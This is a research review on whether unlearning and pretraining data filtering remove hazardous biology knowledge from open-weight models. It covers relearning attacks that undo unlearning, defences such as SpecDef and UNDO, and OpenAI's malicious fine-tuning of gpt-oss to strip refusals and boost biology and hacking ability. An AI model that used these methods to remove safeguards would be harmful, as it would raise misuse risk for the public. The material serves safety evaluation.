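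The researchers also built a model that was certain to retain the facts. They taught it the invented birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right, and then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the unlearning could not alter the layers that had learned the facts. To make the hiding as selective as possible, they had the model keep other birthdays of exactly the same kind. After unlearning, its accuracy was 35% on the targeted birthdays and 82% on the others. Retraining quickly brought accuracy on the targeted birthdays back up to 83%.

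Unlearning can apparently remove a fact, at least when the model has only just learned it. Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then applied the three unlearning methods. After RMU, retraining recovered most of the held-out birthdays. After the other two methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, which is not far from guessing if the original model knew nearly all of them.

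Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, whereas facts learned in pretraining are harder to remove. Finke and colleagues planted behaviors that disappeared after training on unrelated data, which fits this explanation. So a developer who tests an unlearning method on planted facts will probably overestimate how well it works on virology that the model learned in pretraining. However, there is only one such collection of planted facts, and the result was fragile. Retraining had recovered the information from an earlier version, which accidentally listed a few names more than once with different birthdays.

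The test can also miss hidden knowledge. If an unlearning method hid each fact separately, in a different part of the network, recovering some facts might not recover the others. So although high accuracy on held-out facts shows that the knowledge survived, low accuracy doesn't prove that it is gone.

These experiments support only the conclusion that RMU and two simpler unlearning methods left most of the isolated facts learned in pretraining in the weights of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. They don't show that erasure is impossible, or that fine-tuning recovered hidden knowledge every time it later restored a score.

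### Unlearning followed by distillation

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tried to remove the hidden knowledge by discarding the old weights. They unlearned a capability in one model, the teacher, and then used distillation, which trains a second model, the student, to imitate the teacher's outputs. The student started from random weights and learned the desired behavior without the capability that had been suppressed in the teacher.

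They also tested an idealised form of unlearning, which shows why the fresh start matters. They trained a model that had the unwanted knowledge to imitate one that had never been exposed to it. A few steps of fine-tuning could still bring the unwanted capability back. Two models can give the same answers while one still holds knowledge it doesn't use, so training on outputs alone does not guarantee that the knowledge is gone.

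Deeb and Roger's definition helps to explain why a new student is different. If the student starts from random weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs, it can't end up with more information about an answer than those outputs contain:

I(student; Y) ≤ I(teacher's outputs; Y)

A student distilled from an unlearned teacher does not learn knowledge that the teacher holds in its weights but never expresses. This protection depends on how well the unlearning worked. Mixtral-8x7B still scored 34.0% on WMDP biology after RMU, 9 points above chance, and a student could in principle learn the remaining knowledge.

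Training a student from scratch takes far more computing power than unlearning an existing model, so Lee and colleagues propose a method that needs less. Their method, UNDO, adds noise to a copy of the unlearned model and trains that copy to imitate the unlearned original. More noise should destroy more of the hidden knowledge, but it also destroys more general ability, which the training then has to rebuild. A developer can choose the balance between the two by adjusting the amount of noise.

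Lee and colleagues report that UNDO made unlearning on WMDP more robust to further training. This is the best counter-evidence to the view that unlearning only hides knowledge, though the WMDP test used the partly noised copy rather than a fresh student. That copy keeps some of the original weights, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything, and the claim of robustness depends on how hard the researchers tried to recover the knowledge. The proposal is most attractive to developers who already distil their models, because unlearning adds only one step. A fresh student is also similar to a model trained on filtered data, since neither was trained on the hazardous documents.

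### Whether resistance to further training lasts

Other methods leave the old weights in place and are designed to make retraining fail. Deeb and Roger tested one of these, RepNoise, which replaces useful activations on harmful material with noise. They searched a wider range of training settings than in their other experiments and found that the unlearned model, once fine-tuned, scored as well as the fine-tuned original.

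In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) further trained nine versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each treated with a different unlearning or hardening method. The versions initially scored between 20% and 34% on WMDP biology. All nine rose to between about 57% and 67% in every training setting except the mildest, usually within a few dozen steps.

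A developer who tested only the mildest setting could trust a defence too much. A model hardened with TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, rose only from 29.0% to 30.7% in that setting, but it reached at least 60.9% in every stronger one. This doesn't seem to have badly damaged the model, since its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, never more than doubled.

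Unlike Deeb and Roger's experiment, this comparison measures only whether the score recovers, not whether the knowledge was still in the weights or came from the new training. The fast recovery suggests that much of the knowledge was still in the weights. However, RMU and TAR could differ in how much knowledge they hid and how much the new training taught, and the final scores would not show that difference.

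Rosati and colleagues also propose a defence, SpecDef, and show why it can't be permanent. The more sharply a model's error changes as its weights change, the smaller the steps training can safely take. SpecDef rewrites some of the weights so that the model gives the same answers but its error changes far more sharply, which forces training to take tiny steps. The paper proves that this slows ordinary training. It also proves that an attacker who understands SpecDef can undo it by enlarging the model in proportion to its size, and that the same approach undoes many other defences that work by slowing training. SpecDef slows relearning without removing any knowledge, so slow relearning isn't evidence of erasure.

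In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an attacker training for longer. They applied six defences to four open-weight models and trained each combination at three speeds. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On Llama-3.1-8B at the fastest speed, the six defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

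Some defences were weaker than others. One, VAA, kept harmfulness low on Zephyr-7B at every point measured. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as the model's general ability fell, which would leave an attacker with a less useful model. This is still a partial success for a defence, and reporting only harmfulness would hide it.

These results are about compliance with harmful requests, so they bear on unlearning only indirectly. One of the six defences began as a method for unlearning WMDP biology, but Zloczower and colleagues retargeted it at harmful answers. Their argument about durability should still apply to unlearning. A developer has to choose a defence before release and usually tests it against an attack of limited length, but anyone who has the weights can continue the attack past that limit.

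Casper and colleagues also argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome. This is probably right, but if unlearning has really removed a model's knowledge of biology, finding enough data may be the hardest part of restoring it.

### What a recovered multiple-choice score shows

All the WMDP results above are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and a model can choose the right letter without being able to write a usable answer. Li and colleagues scored each question by checking which of A, B, C and D the model assigned the highest probability. When they asked Yi-34B questions without the four options after unlearning, it wrote gibberish. Retraining on multiple-choice questions could restore a model's accuracy at choosing letters without restoring its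 ability to write coherently about the subject.

Hofstätter and colleagues' circuit-broken models had a gap of this kind when prompted, and only fine-tuning closed it. Fine-tuning may also restore an unlearned model's long answers about biology, but a WMDP score can't be used to tell whether it does.

Scores on the biology questions may also reflect memorisation. Li and colleagues drew many of these questions from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data, and they accept that a model that has memorised a statement may do as well as one that understands it. Relearning may therefore have restored recall of statements about virology without restoring much ability to reason with them.

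A low WMDP score after unlearning also doesn't show that the knowledge is gone, because a model with that score can regain most of its accuracy after a little training. Li and colleagues argue that a low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help with a weapon, which is plausible for a model that never learned the subject but doesn't follow for one that has been through unlearning. Scores below 25%, the level expected from guessing, don't indicate extra forgetting either. One model in Rosati and colleagues' comparison started at 20.4%. It may have favoured an answer letter that happened to be wrong more often, or retained enough knowledge to avoid some of the right answers.

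The held-out-facts test is hard to extend to skills. Deeb and Roger removed the skill-based questions from WMDP because practice on one such question helps with the next. Programming is their example of a capability that is hard to split into independent halves. Troubleshooting a failed experiment has the same problem, since an experimenter uses the same habits of reasoning each time. The clearest evidence about hidden knowledge therefore concerns isolated facts.

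An evaluator could better test whether retraining recovers skill by giving long tasks to the original, unlearned and retrained models and having experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The original model's score would serve as the reference. If the retrained model matched it on long tasks whose content was absent from the retraining, that would be much better evidence of recovered skill than any number of correct multiple-choice answers.

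## Teaching knowledge the model never had

An unlearned model once had the knowledge, so a short training run may bring it back. If a developer kept the relevant documents out of pretraining, fine-tuning has little or nothing to bring back and must teach the subject. Teaching facts this way is slow and can damage the model's existing knowledge. Putting the missing document in the prompt is sometimes much quicker.

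### Why models learn new facts slowly

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out which answers the model could already give, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking the most probable answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, and 36% of the facts fell into this category. This is the many-samples check applied to single facts, so some of the "unknown" facts may have been in the weights even though the model never produced them in testing.

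The researchers then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. PaLM 2-S learned the known facts much faster than the unknown ones. Its accuracy on test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned all the facts.

A known fact needs only a small correction, because the model already connects the question with the right answer to some degree. For an unknown fact, training has to create that connection, and doing so for one fact hardly helps with the next. Even after 50 passes through a training set made up entirely of unknown facts, PaLM 2-S answered only 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly. (In terms of excess description length, each isolated fact brings its own bits.)

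Learning new facts also made the model give more false answers about other facts. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple equation to the results:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

where K is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer from the training set, as a share of the whole set, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half of the training set is unknown and the model has learned only the known half, the equation predicts an accuracy of about 40.6%. Once it has learned the other half too, the prediction falls to 36.4%.

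The damage was much worse when every training example was unknown. PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of the questions in its best-known category correctly after a few passes, but only 55.8% after 50. Stopping early avoids most of this harm but leaves most of the new facts unlearned. An evaluator who fine-tunes on unfamiliar material can therefore get too low a score by stopping too soon or by training for too long.

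*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier studies mixed several types of knowledge in the same training run, and it trains on each type separately to look more closely at the cause. It also cites a finding that learning new facts makes a model more likely to produce the new answers in unrelated contexts. That would explain why false answers spread to facts the training never mentioned.

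*Gradual Learning* (2024) reports a widespread view that fine-tuning mainly draws on existing knowledge and has limited capacity to add more. That capacity does seem limited, but PaLM 2-S eventually learned every fact in its training set, which presented each one only as a question with a short answer. Lampinen and colleagues got much better results from fine-tuning when they added rephrasings and reversals of each document, so some of the difficulty probably comes from how trainers present the facts.

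### Models trained without the hazardous documents

The most direct test of missing knowledge is to train the same model with and without the relevant documents. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The last 50 billion tokens contained extra instructional and specialist text.

The first filter was a list of 6,178 technical terms that another language model extracted from papers related to biological threats. The filter flagged any document that contained two or more of them. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the relevant ones, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the last stage. In other versions, a classifier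 reviewed the flagged documents and returned some to the training data. Filtering increased computation by less than 1%.

The researchers measured the effect with WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, well above chance, so they kept only 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer options alone. They also made a cloze version of the test, which presents each answer separately and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability.

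| Training data | Multiple choice (%) | Cloze (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Term list in both stages | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Term list in the main stage, classifier review in the last | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |
| Classifier review in both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 |

Filtering brought the models down to about the level of guessing on the cloze test, but they stayed 9 to 10 points above it on multiple choice. Some of those points may come from knowledge of general biology, and some from habits that help with any multiple-choice question. Filtering had little effect on general knowledge, and the MMLU score was almost unchanged when the last stage used classifier review.

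The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, so filtering had only 18 points above chance to remove on multiple choice and 11 on the cloze test. The experiment shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning a set of facts, but not how well the same filter would work on a frontier model, which trains on far more text and can infer some of the answers.

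### How much training the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on papers related to biological threats. For comparison, they used circuit-breaking to make the unfiltered model unlearn the hazardous material. The filtered models resisted the fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the models protected after training.

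A second experiment separates hidden knowledge from missing knowledge more clearly. The researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its score, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights. The filtered models' scores did not change.

However, test scores can rise without the model learning the subject. O'Brien and colleagues also trained filtered models on false documents about biological threats, hoping to make the truth harder to learn later. This often raised the models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, and the researchers suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. Some of the improvement after fine-tuning on real papers may have the same cause.

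In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) give less weight to the 10,000 steps. They treat this figure as the amount of training that recovers the lost performance, about 0.06% of the tokens used in pretraining, and estimate that it would cost less than $100 in computing time. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable documents and knows how to fine-tune a language model. Getting the documents and learning to fine-tune can both be serious obstacles, but computing power isn't one at this scale.

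### Why other studies found filtering less durable

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) reports a much smaller advantage for filtering over unlearning. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. The model trained on filtered documents needed only 1.5 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one treated with the unlearning method RMU.

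Filtering individual tokens worked much better. The researchers hid the medical words and phrases within each document and kept the rest. The resulting model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model. Before fine-tuning, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

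Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also studied medicine. They removed the documents with the most medical content, 20% of all training tokens, before training their largest model, which had about 1 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, that model predicted such papers as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

That is roughly the length of a novel, which is far too little to teach medicine. Most of the improvement probably came from learning the style of medical papers, such as their usual phrases and structure. A model that has rarely seen such papers can get much better at predicting their text this way without learning many medical facts. This would also help explain the disagreement with *Deep Ignorance*, which tested whether models could pick out correct answers. The filters differ too. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too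 much, whereas Rathi and Radford balanced missed documents against harmless ones removed by mistake.

Glarou and Jaggi's main proposal is to filter the data and also periodically train the model, during pretraining, to predict medical documents worse. With this method, the largest model needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, 20 times as many as with filtering alone, though neither model had learned from those documents in the normal way. The amount of training a model needs therefore depends on how readily it learns as well as on how much knowledge it lacks, so an evaluator can't infer the missing knowledge directly from the amount of training.

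### Putting the missing documents in the prompt

Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked the models each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one.

Prompting can work better than training when a model lacks the relevant knowledge. One abstract in the prompt was enough for a filtered model to answer a question about it, while fine-tuning on the collection of papers the abstract came from took thousands of steps to make much difference. Lampinen and colleagues got similar results with invented facts.

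The circuit-broken models mostly failed even when given the abstract. Filtering keeps a model from learning dangerous material but leaves it able to use a document that contains it, whereas circuit-breaking disrupts that ability. O'Brien and colleagues recommend using both, though no combination withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also calls for several layers of defence, because filtering does not limit what a model can do with dangerous information from a search tool.

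These questions were an easy test of prompting. The researchers asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial with the abstract at hand, so answering them took little more than reading comprehension. They also point out that someone who can find the right document may not need the model to read it. Planning or correcting an experiment requires many facts at once, often including some that nobody has written down in one place, and a beginner may not know which documents to look for. Training might have an advantage in such work that the 1,000 questions could not measure.

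A filtered model's score without documents is weak evidence of what the model could do with a search tool. Evaluators should include a search tool in the test if attackers would have one.

### Why halving the biology data changed so little

OpenAI reduced the biology data for its open-weight model gpt-oss much less drastically. Wallace and colleagues report that the company reused an earlier filter for hazardous content and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To see whether the halving mattered, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model without the same reduction. The two models scored similarly on general science and mathematics tests. The researchers trained both models in the same way not to refuse requests, then tested them on biology.

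They expected gpt-oss to do worse, but its biology scores were in line with its general ability, so they conclude that the reduction brought no easy gain in safety. They also suggest, cautiously, that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology. That is plausible for the kind of material OpenAI halved, since the model had apparently learned enough from the remaining half, but the same conclusion doesn't follow for material that the hazard filter removed altogether.

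The result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because training documents repeat one another. Dropping half of them at random removes mostly repetition, while thorough filtering can remove every copy of a fact. Suppose 20 documents state the same fact. If the developer drops half of all documents at random, about ten of the 20 remain, and the chance of losing all of them is about one in a million. A filter that catches 98% of such documents leaves 0.4 on average and removes all 20 about two thirds of the time. This assumes that the filter's errors are independent, but in practice it may miss several similar documents together.

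Even thorough filtering can leave enough text for a model to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from short passages in English documents. They found that a poor classifier could still filter well if the developer set it to remove more text, though this also removed more harmless material.

The tests also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked for particular facts, whereas OpenAI's biology tests included finding errors in laboratory protocols and working out why experiments had failed. A strong reasoning model can do some of this troubleshooting with general knowledge of biology. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

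OpenAI's comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in relevant ways besides their biology data. If o4-mini was worse at biology for some other reason, the comparison could hide a real effect of halving gpt-oss's biology data. Retraining gpt-oss on the full data would settle this but be very expensive.

### Genome and protein models

Developers also filter data for models that learn from biological sequences instead of text. Evo 2, an open-weight model, predicts DNA sequences much as a language model predicts words. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data.

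Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that after brief fine-tuning on related viruses, Evo 2 predicted the sequences of a species it had not seen about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. The improvement transferred poorly to more distantly related viruses. In one experiment, the model's perplexity fell by about 20% but stayed above its level on harmless sequences, and in another it did not fall significantly even after much longer training.

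Wei and colleagues also found signs of the excluded capability before any fine-tuning. They trained linear probes to predict the measured effects of mutations from Evo 2's activations, and the probes did about as well as a comparable model whose developers had not filtered its data. Scale AI, where several of the researchers worked, describes this in its summary as harmful knowledge the model retained, but adds that the predictions are too unreliable for misuse because their correlation with the measured effects is only about 0.2.

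"Retained" may be the wrong word, because viral proteins obey the same chemistry as other proteins, and a model could learn something about them from those other proteins without training on any excluded genome. The researchers also trained the probes on 5,600 measured mutations from the same experiments that supplied the test data, so the probes may have learned part of what they predicted from that training.

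Neither explanation is easy to check without an unfiltered Evo 2. Maiwald and colleagues raise the same problem about a 2025 study by Black and colleagues, which improved some of Evo 2's dual-use capabilities (those with both beneficial and harmful uses) by fine-tuning it on viral genomes excluded from its original training data. Nobody knows how well the model would have done without the filtering.

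Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained their own protein models, with up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins weakened the models' predictions about them, more so in larger models, and hardly affected other predictions. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. This took more computing power for larger models, but never more than about $80 worth.

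The same study shows how much the calculated share of the gap recovered depends on which version of the unfiltered model is used for comparison. Fine-tuning a filtered model on laboratory measurements from only non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral proteins from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model without fine-tuning. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, and the filtered model was still 0.091 behind it.

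These results are weak evidence about text models. Related viruses have similar genomes, so a model that learns one genome has learned much of the others, which is not true of isolated facts. Predicting sequences is also a very different task from answering questions or planning experiments. The studies do suggest that filtering protects least when the excluded material closely resembles something the model can still learn from. Filtering may therefore protect less against skills such as troubleshooting, which are similar across harmless and hazardous biology, than against isolated facts.

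### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Teaching material can also come from another model. Kaunismaa and colleagues (January 2026) found that training a weaker model on a stronger model's harmless chemistry answers closed part of the gap between the two, while training it on its own answers did not.

A model's own answers contain only what it could already produce, so training on them can make a skill more reliable but can add few, if any, facts. The stronger model's answers must have supplied something more. New knowledge is the obvious candidate, but it could also be better demonstrations, which helped Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models even though they already had the skill. The contrast between the two kinds of answers therefore suggests but does not prove that the stronger model's answers taught new knowledge.

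## What domain fine-tuning added in biology and cybersecurity evaluations

OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss, and found that training it on biology and hacking added fairly little. Once the model had stopped refusing, browsing and biology training together raised its score by fewer than ten percentage points on each of four biology benchmarks. The gain from training on hacking challenges was too small to distinguish from chance.

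Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tested it using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They trained the model to be as capable as possible in two hazardous areas, biology and cybersecurity, then measured the result and kept the weights private. Developers of other open-weight models had usually estimated the potential for harm from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but refusal rates are little help in assessing a model that anyone can retrain.

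The researchers worked with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, with about 117 billion parameters. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk area OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from the danger threshold there and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change that.

### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The imagined attacker has technical skill, good RL infrastructure, the means to collect training data on the harmful subject, and perhaps a seven-figure compute budget in US dollars. This attacker could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on it.

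A budget of $1 million is generous. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, nearly a quarter of that run. The researchers also used OpenAI's RL software for training its own reasoning models, and few attackers could match that software.

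"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" first creates a refusal-free version of gpt-oss, which serves as the helpful-only baseline. For biology, it uses RL with browsing and adds training material on the subject. For cybersecurity, it uses RL on capture-the-flag challenges. Because gpt-oss had already been through extensive RL, the expected result was improvement in particular skills and no dramatic change in general ability.

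The researchers mainly compared the tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that didn't refuse biology questions. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the tuned gpt-oss scored below o3, the researchers could infer that it was below High too. This inference is valid only if the more dangerous of the two models also scores higher on the benchmarks.

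The other comparisons were with three open-weight models from Chinese developers, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, none of which the researchers fine-tuned. A tuned gpt-oss would add little to the existing danger if attackers could already download something as capable.

### Where the biology gains came from

Wallace and colleagues tested the model after each stage, so readers can separate the effect of ending refusals from that of browsing and biology training. The table gives scores in percent.

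| Benchmark | Released model | Refusals removed | Browsing added | Biology training added | o3 | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

For TroubleshootingBench, a new benchmark, scientists wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves that were not available online, then described what would happen if someone carried out a step wrongly. The model has to find the mistake. A fourth benchmark uses multiple-choice questions to test tacit knowledge, which people usually pick up from colleagues or from doing the work. The model's score on it rose from about 67% without refusals to about 76%, and almost all of the gain apparently came at the browsing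 stage.

The researchers conclude that most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from browsing. On the long-form questions, ending refusals accounts for 62.5 points of the 71.5-point improvement. The other three benchmarks use harmless stand-ins for hazardous work, which the released model rarely refused, so an evaluator who tested only those three would have found no benefit from ending refusals.

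Browsing raised scores clearly more than biology training on the tacit-knowledge questions and slightly more on ProtocolQA. On the other two benchmarks, biology training added a fraction of a point more than browsing. The claim about browsing therefore holds for the four benchmarks together but depends heavily on the tacit-knowledge questions.

It is also unclear how much of the browsing gain required training. OpenAI had already taught the released gpt-oss to search the web and open pages, and the malicious fine-tuning was meant to improve this skill. Connecting the released model to a browser without further training might give part of the same gain. Because the final scores were obtained with a browser, they also don't show how much biology the model itself learned.

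Browsing and biology training together closed 95% of the gap between the refusal-free model and o3 on the long-form questions (9.0 of 9.5 points), compared with 34% on ProtocolQA and 24% on TroubleshootingBench. The 95% figure is high mainly because the refusal-free model already scored close to o3 on the long-form questions.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. ProtocolQA had 108 questions, so if the model answered each one once, a score of 28% has a standard error of about 4 points. The score dropped by 4 points when the researchers trained the model not to refuse, although this training was not meant to affect protocol debugging and the model rarely refused these questions. That drop is larger than either the gain from biology training or the later gain from browsing.

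The researchers also tried using more computation by having the model answer each tacit-knowledge question many times and taking the most common answer, but this brought no further improvement. Voting removes random errors, but it doesn't help when the model usually gives the same wrong answer.

### How the tuned model compared with experts

Whether the tuned model beat the human experts depends on the benchmark and on how OpenAI calculated the expert score. On tacit knowledge, the tuned model scored above an expert at the 80th percentile (63%) but below the expert consensus (80%), which uses the experts' most common answer to each question. The consensus is the stricter standard because a group answering this way can do much better than most of its members.

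Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while OpenAI describes it as the consensus of 19 scientists and gives 42% as the median. The tuned model scored 28.2%, well below both the baseline and the median, even though the researchers had added training material on finding faults in protocols.

On the long-form questions, the tuned model scored more than three times as high as the experts, but that doesn't mean it would help an attacker more than an expert would. Another language model graded the answers against detailed written criteria, and a model's long, thorough answers may meet more of these than a person's would. The questions also test information and planning, whereas ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench test whether the model can work out why an experiment failed. The tuned model was much weaker at troubleshooting,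 and a novice in the lab would need a lot of help with it.

### What SecureBio found

OpenAI also had SecureBio test the model on four of SecureBio's own benchmarks, which covered work with particular human pathogens, common methods in molecular biology, virology troubleshooting, and specialised questions that only a few biologists could answer. For the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio used 101 questions that don't need an image, because gpt-oss reads only text.

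On average, the tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It did better here than in OpenAI's own tests, where it trailed o3 on three of the four benchmarks and led by a single point on tacit knowledge. SecureBio's work also included long design tasks, tasks for agents and manual probing by experts. OpenAI reports that, based on all of this work, SecureBio placed the tuned model below o3 in reliability and depth.

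The two accounts are compatible, since a model can match another on short questions and still be less reliable on a long task. But they make the argument from o3 less secure, because if the tuned gpt-oss is about equal to o3 on one set of biology tests, the conclusion that it is below High depends on how far below High o3 was.

### Whether gpt-oss added to what was already available

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the research, and OpenAI found that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like more of an advance over the models attackers could already download.

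The tuned gpt-oss was still the most capable open-weight model overall. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly higher than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA. The differences on the long-form questions were within the noise. On TroubleshootingBench, both the original and the tuned gpt-oss were significantly better than the other open models.

This comparison favours gpt-oss, because only gpt-oss received malicious fine-tuning and the other models lacked its tools. The researchers also needed special prompts to get past the other models' refusals, which may have lowered those models' scores. They did, though, include Perplexity's Deep Research, a commercial product apparently based on DeepSeek R1 with browsing, to estimate what a browser would add. If the other models had received the same training, gpt-oss's lead would probably have been smaller.

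The same bias makes the results less reassuring about open-weight models in general. A small lead over untuned rivals means that gpt-oss adds little risk of its own, but attackers could tune those rivals. Wallace and colleagues accept that developers must also consider absolute risk. Otherwise, a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any developer taking a large step.

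### Training on hacking challenges

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges that were at high-school or college level or had no assigned level. They used Cybench, a public set of challenges, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The model had a command line and a browser, and the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions. A challenge counted as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded.

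The tuned model scored slightly higher than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the error bars. OpenAI reports that it scored 3 percentage points below o3. The error bars probably understate the uncertainty because Wallace and colleagues calculated them by resampling the model's attempts at each challenge, which does not account for how the result might change with a different set of challenges.

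The harder test used five cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model has to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. Every model scored 0% without hints. With 30 attempts at each range, a true success rate of up to about 10% per attempt could still produce no successes.

Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% unless they had hints, which implies some successes with hints, but OpenAI reports that no model solved any range even with hints. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss and OpenAI tested the released version, which may explain the difference. By either account, the models were far from running such an attack on their own.

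The researchers then tried other ways to raise the hacking score:

- SFT on successful attempts by a stronger OpenAI model, both as written and reworded by gpt-oss
- having the model propose several next steps at each point and choose the best
- giving the model more attempts at each challenge.

None of these added more than 4 percentage points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's score. The failure of SFT is surprising because Kaunismaa and colleagues found that a stronger model's answers helped a weaker one in chemistry. One possible reason for the difference is that the chemistry answers contained facts the weaker model lacked, whereas a record of solving one hacking challenge contains little that helps with the next unless the model can learn the general approach.

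To estimate what a very patient attacker could do, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

share solved (%) = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, k is the number of attempts and α adjusts for attempts that tend to fail in the same way. With α = 1, the attempts are independent. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. On the fitted curve, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

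This extrapolates far from a curve based on at most 16 attempts, but the researchers draw a sensible distinction from it. Someone searching public source code for flaws on a private machine can tolerate hundreds of failures, but someone attacking a live network usually can't, because each failure may alert its defenders.

### Why the training added so little

Removing refusals and adding browsing, the two changes that had helped most in biology, did little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to use it in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up information that helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

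When Wallace and colleagues examined the model's failures, they found that it misjudged how long a command could run, wasted time on slow ones, made errors with its tools, ignored hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. These are weaknesses in general agent skills rather than in hacking knowledge. The researchers argue that OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in those skills, so a little more practice on hacking challenges was unlikely to add much.

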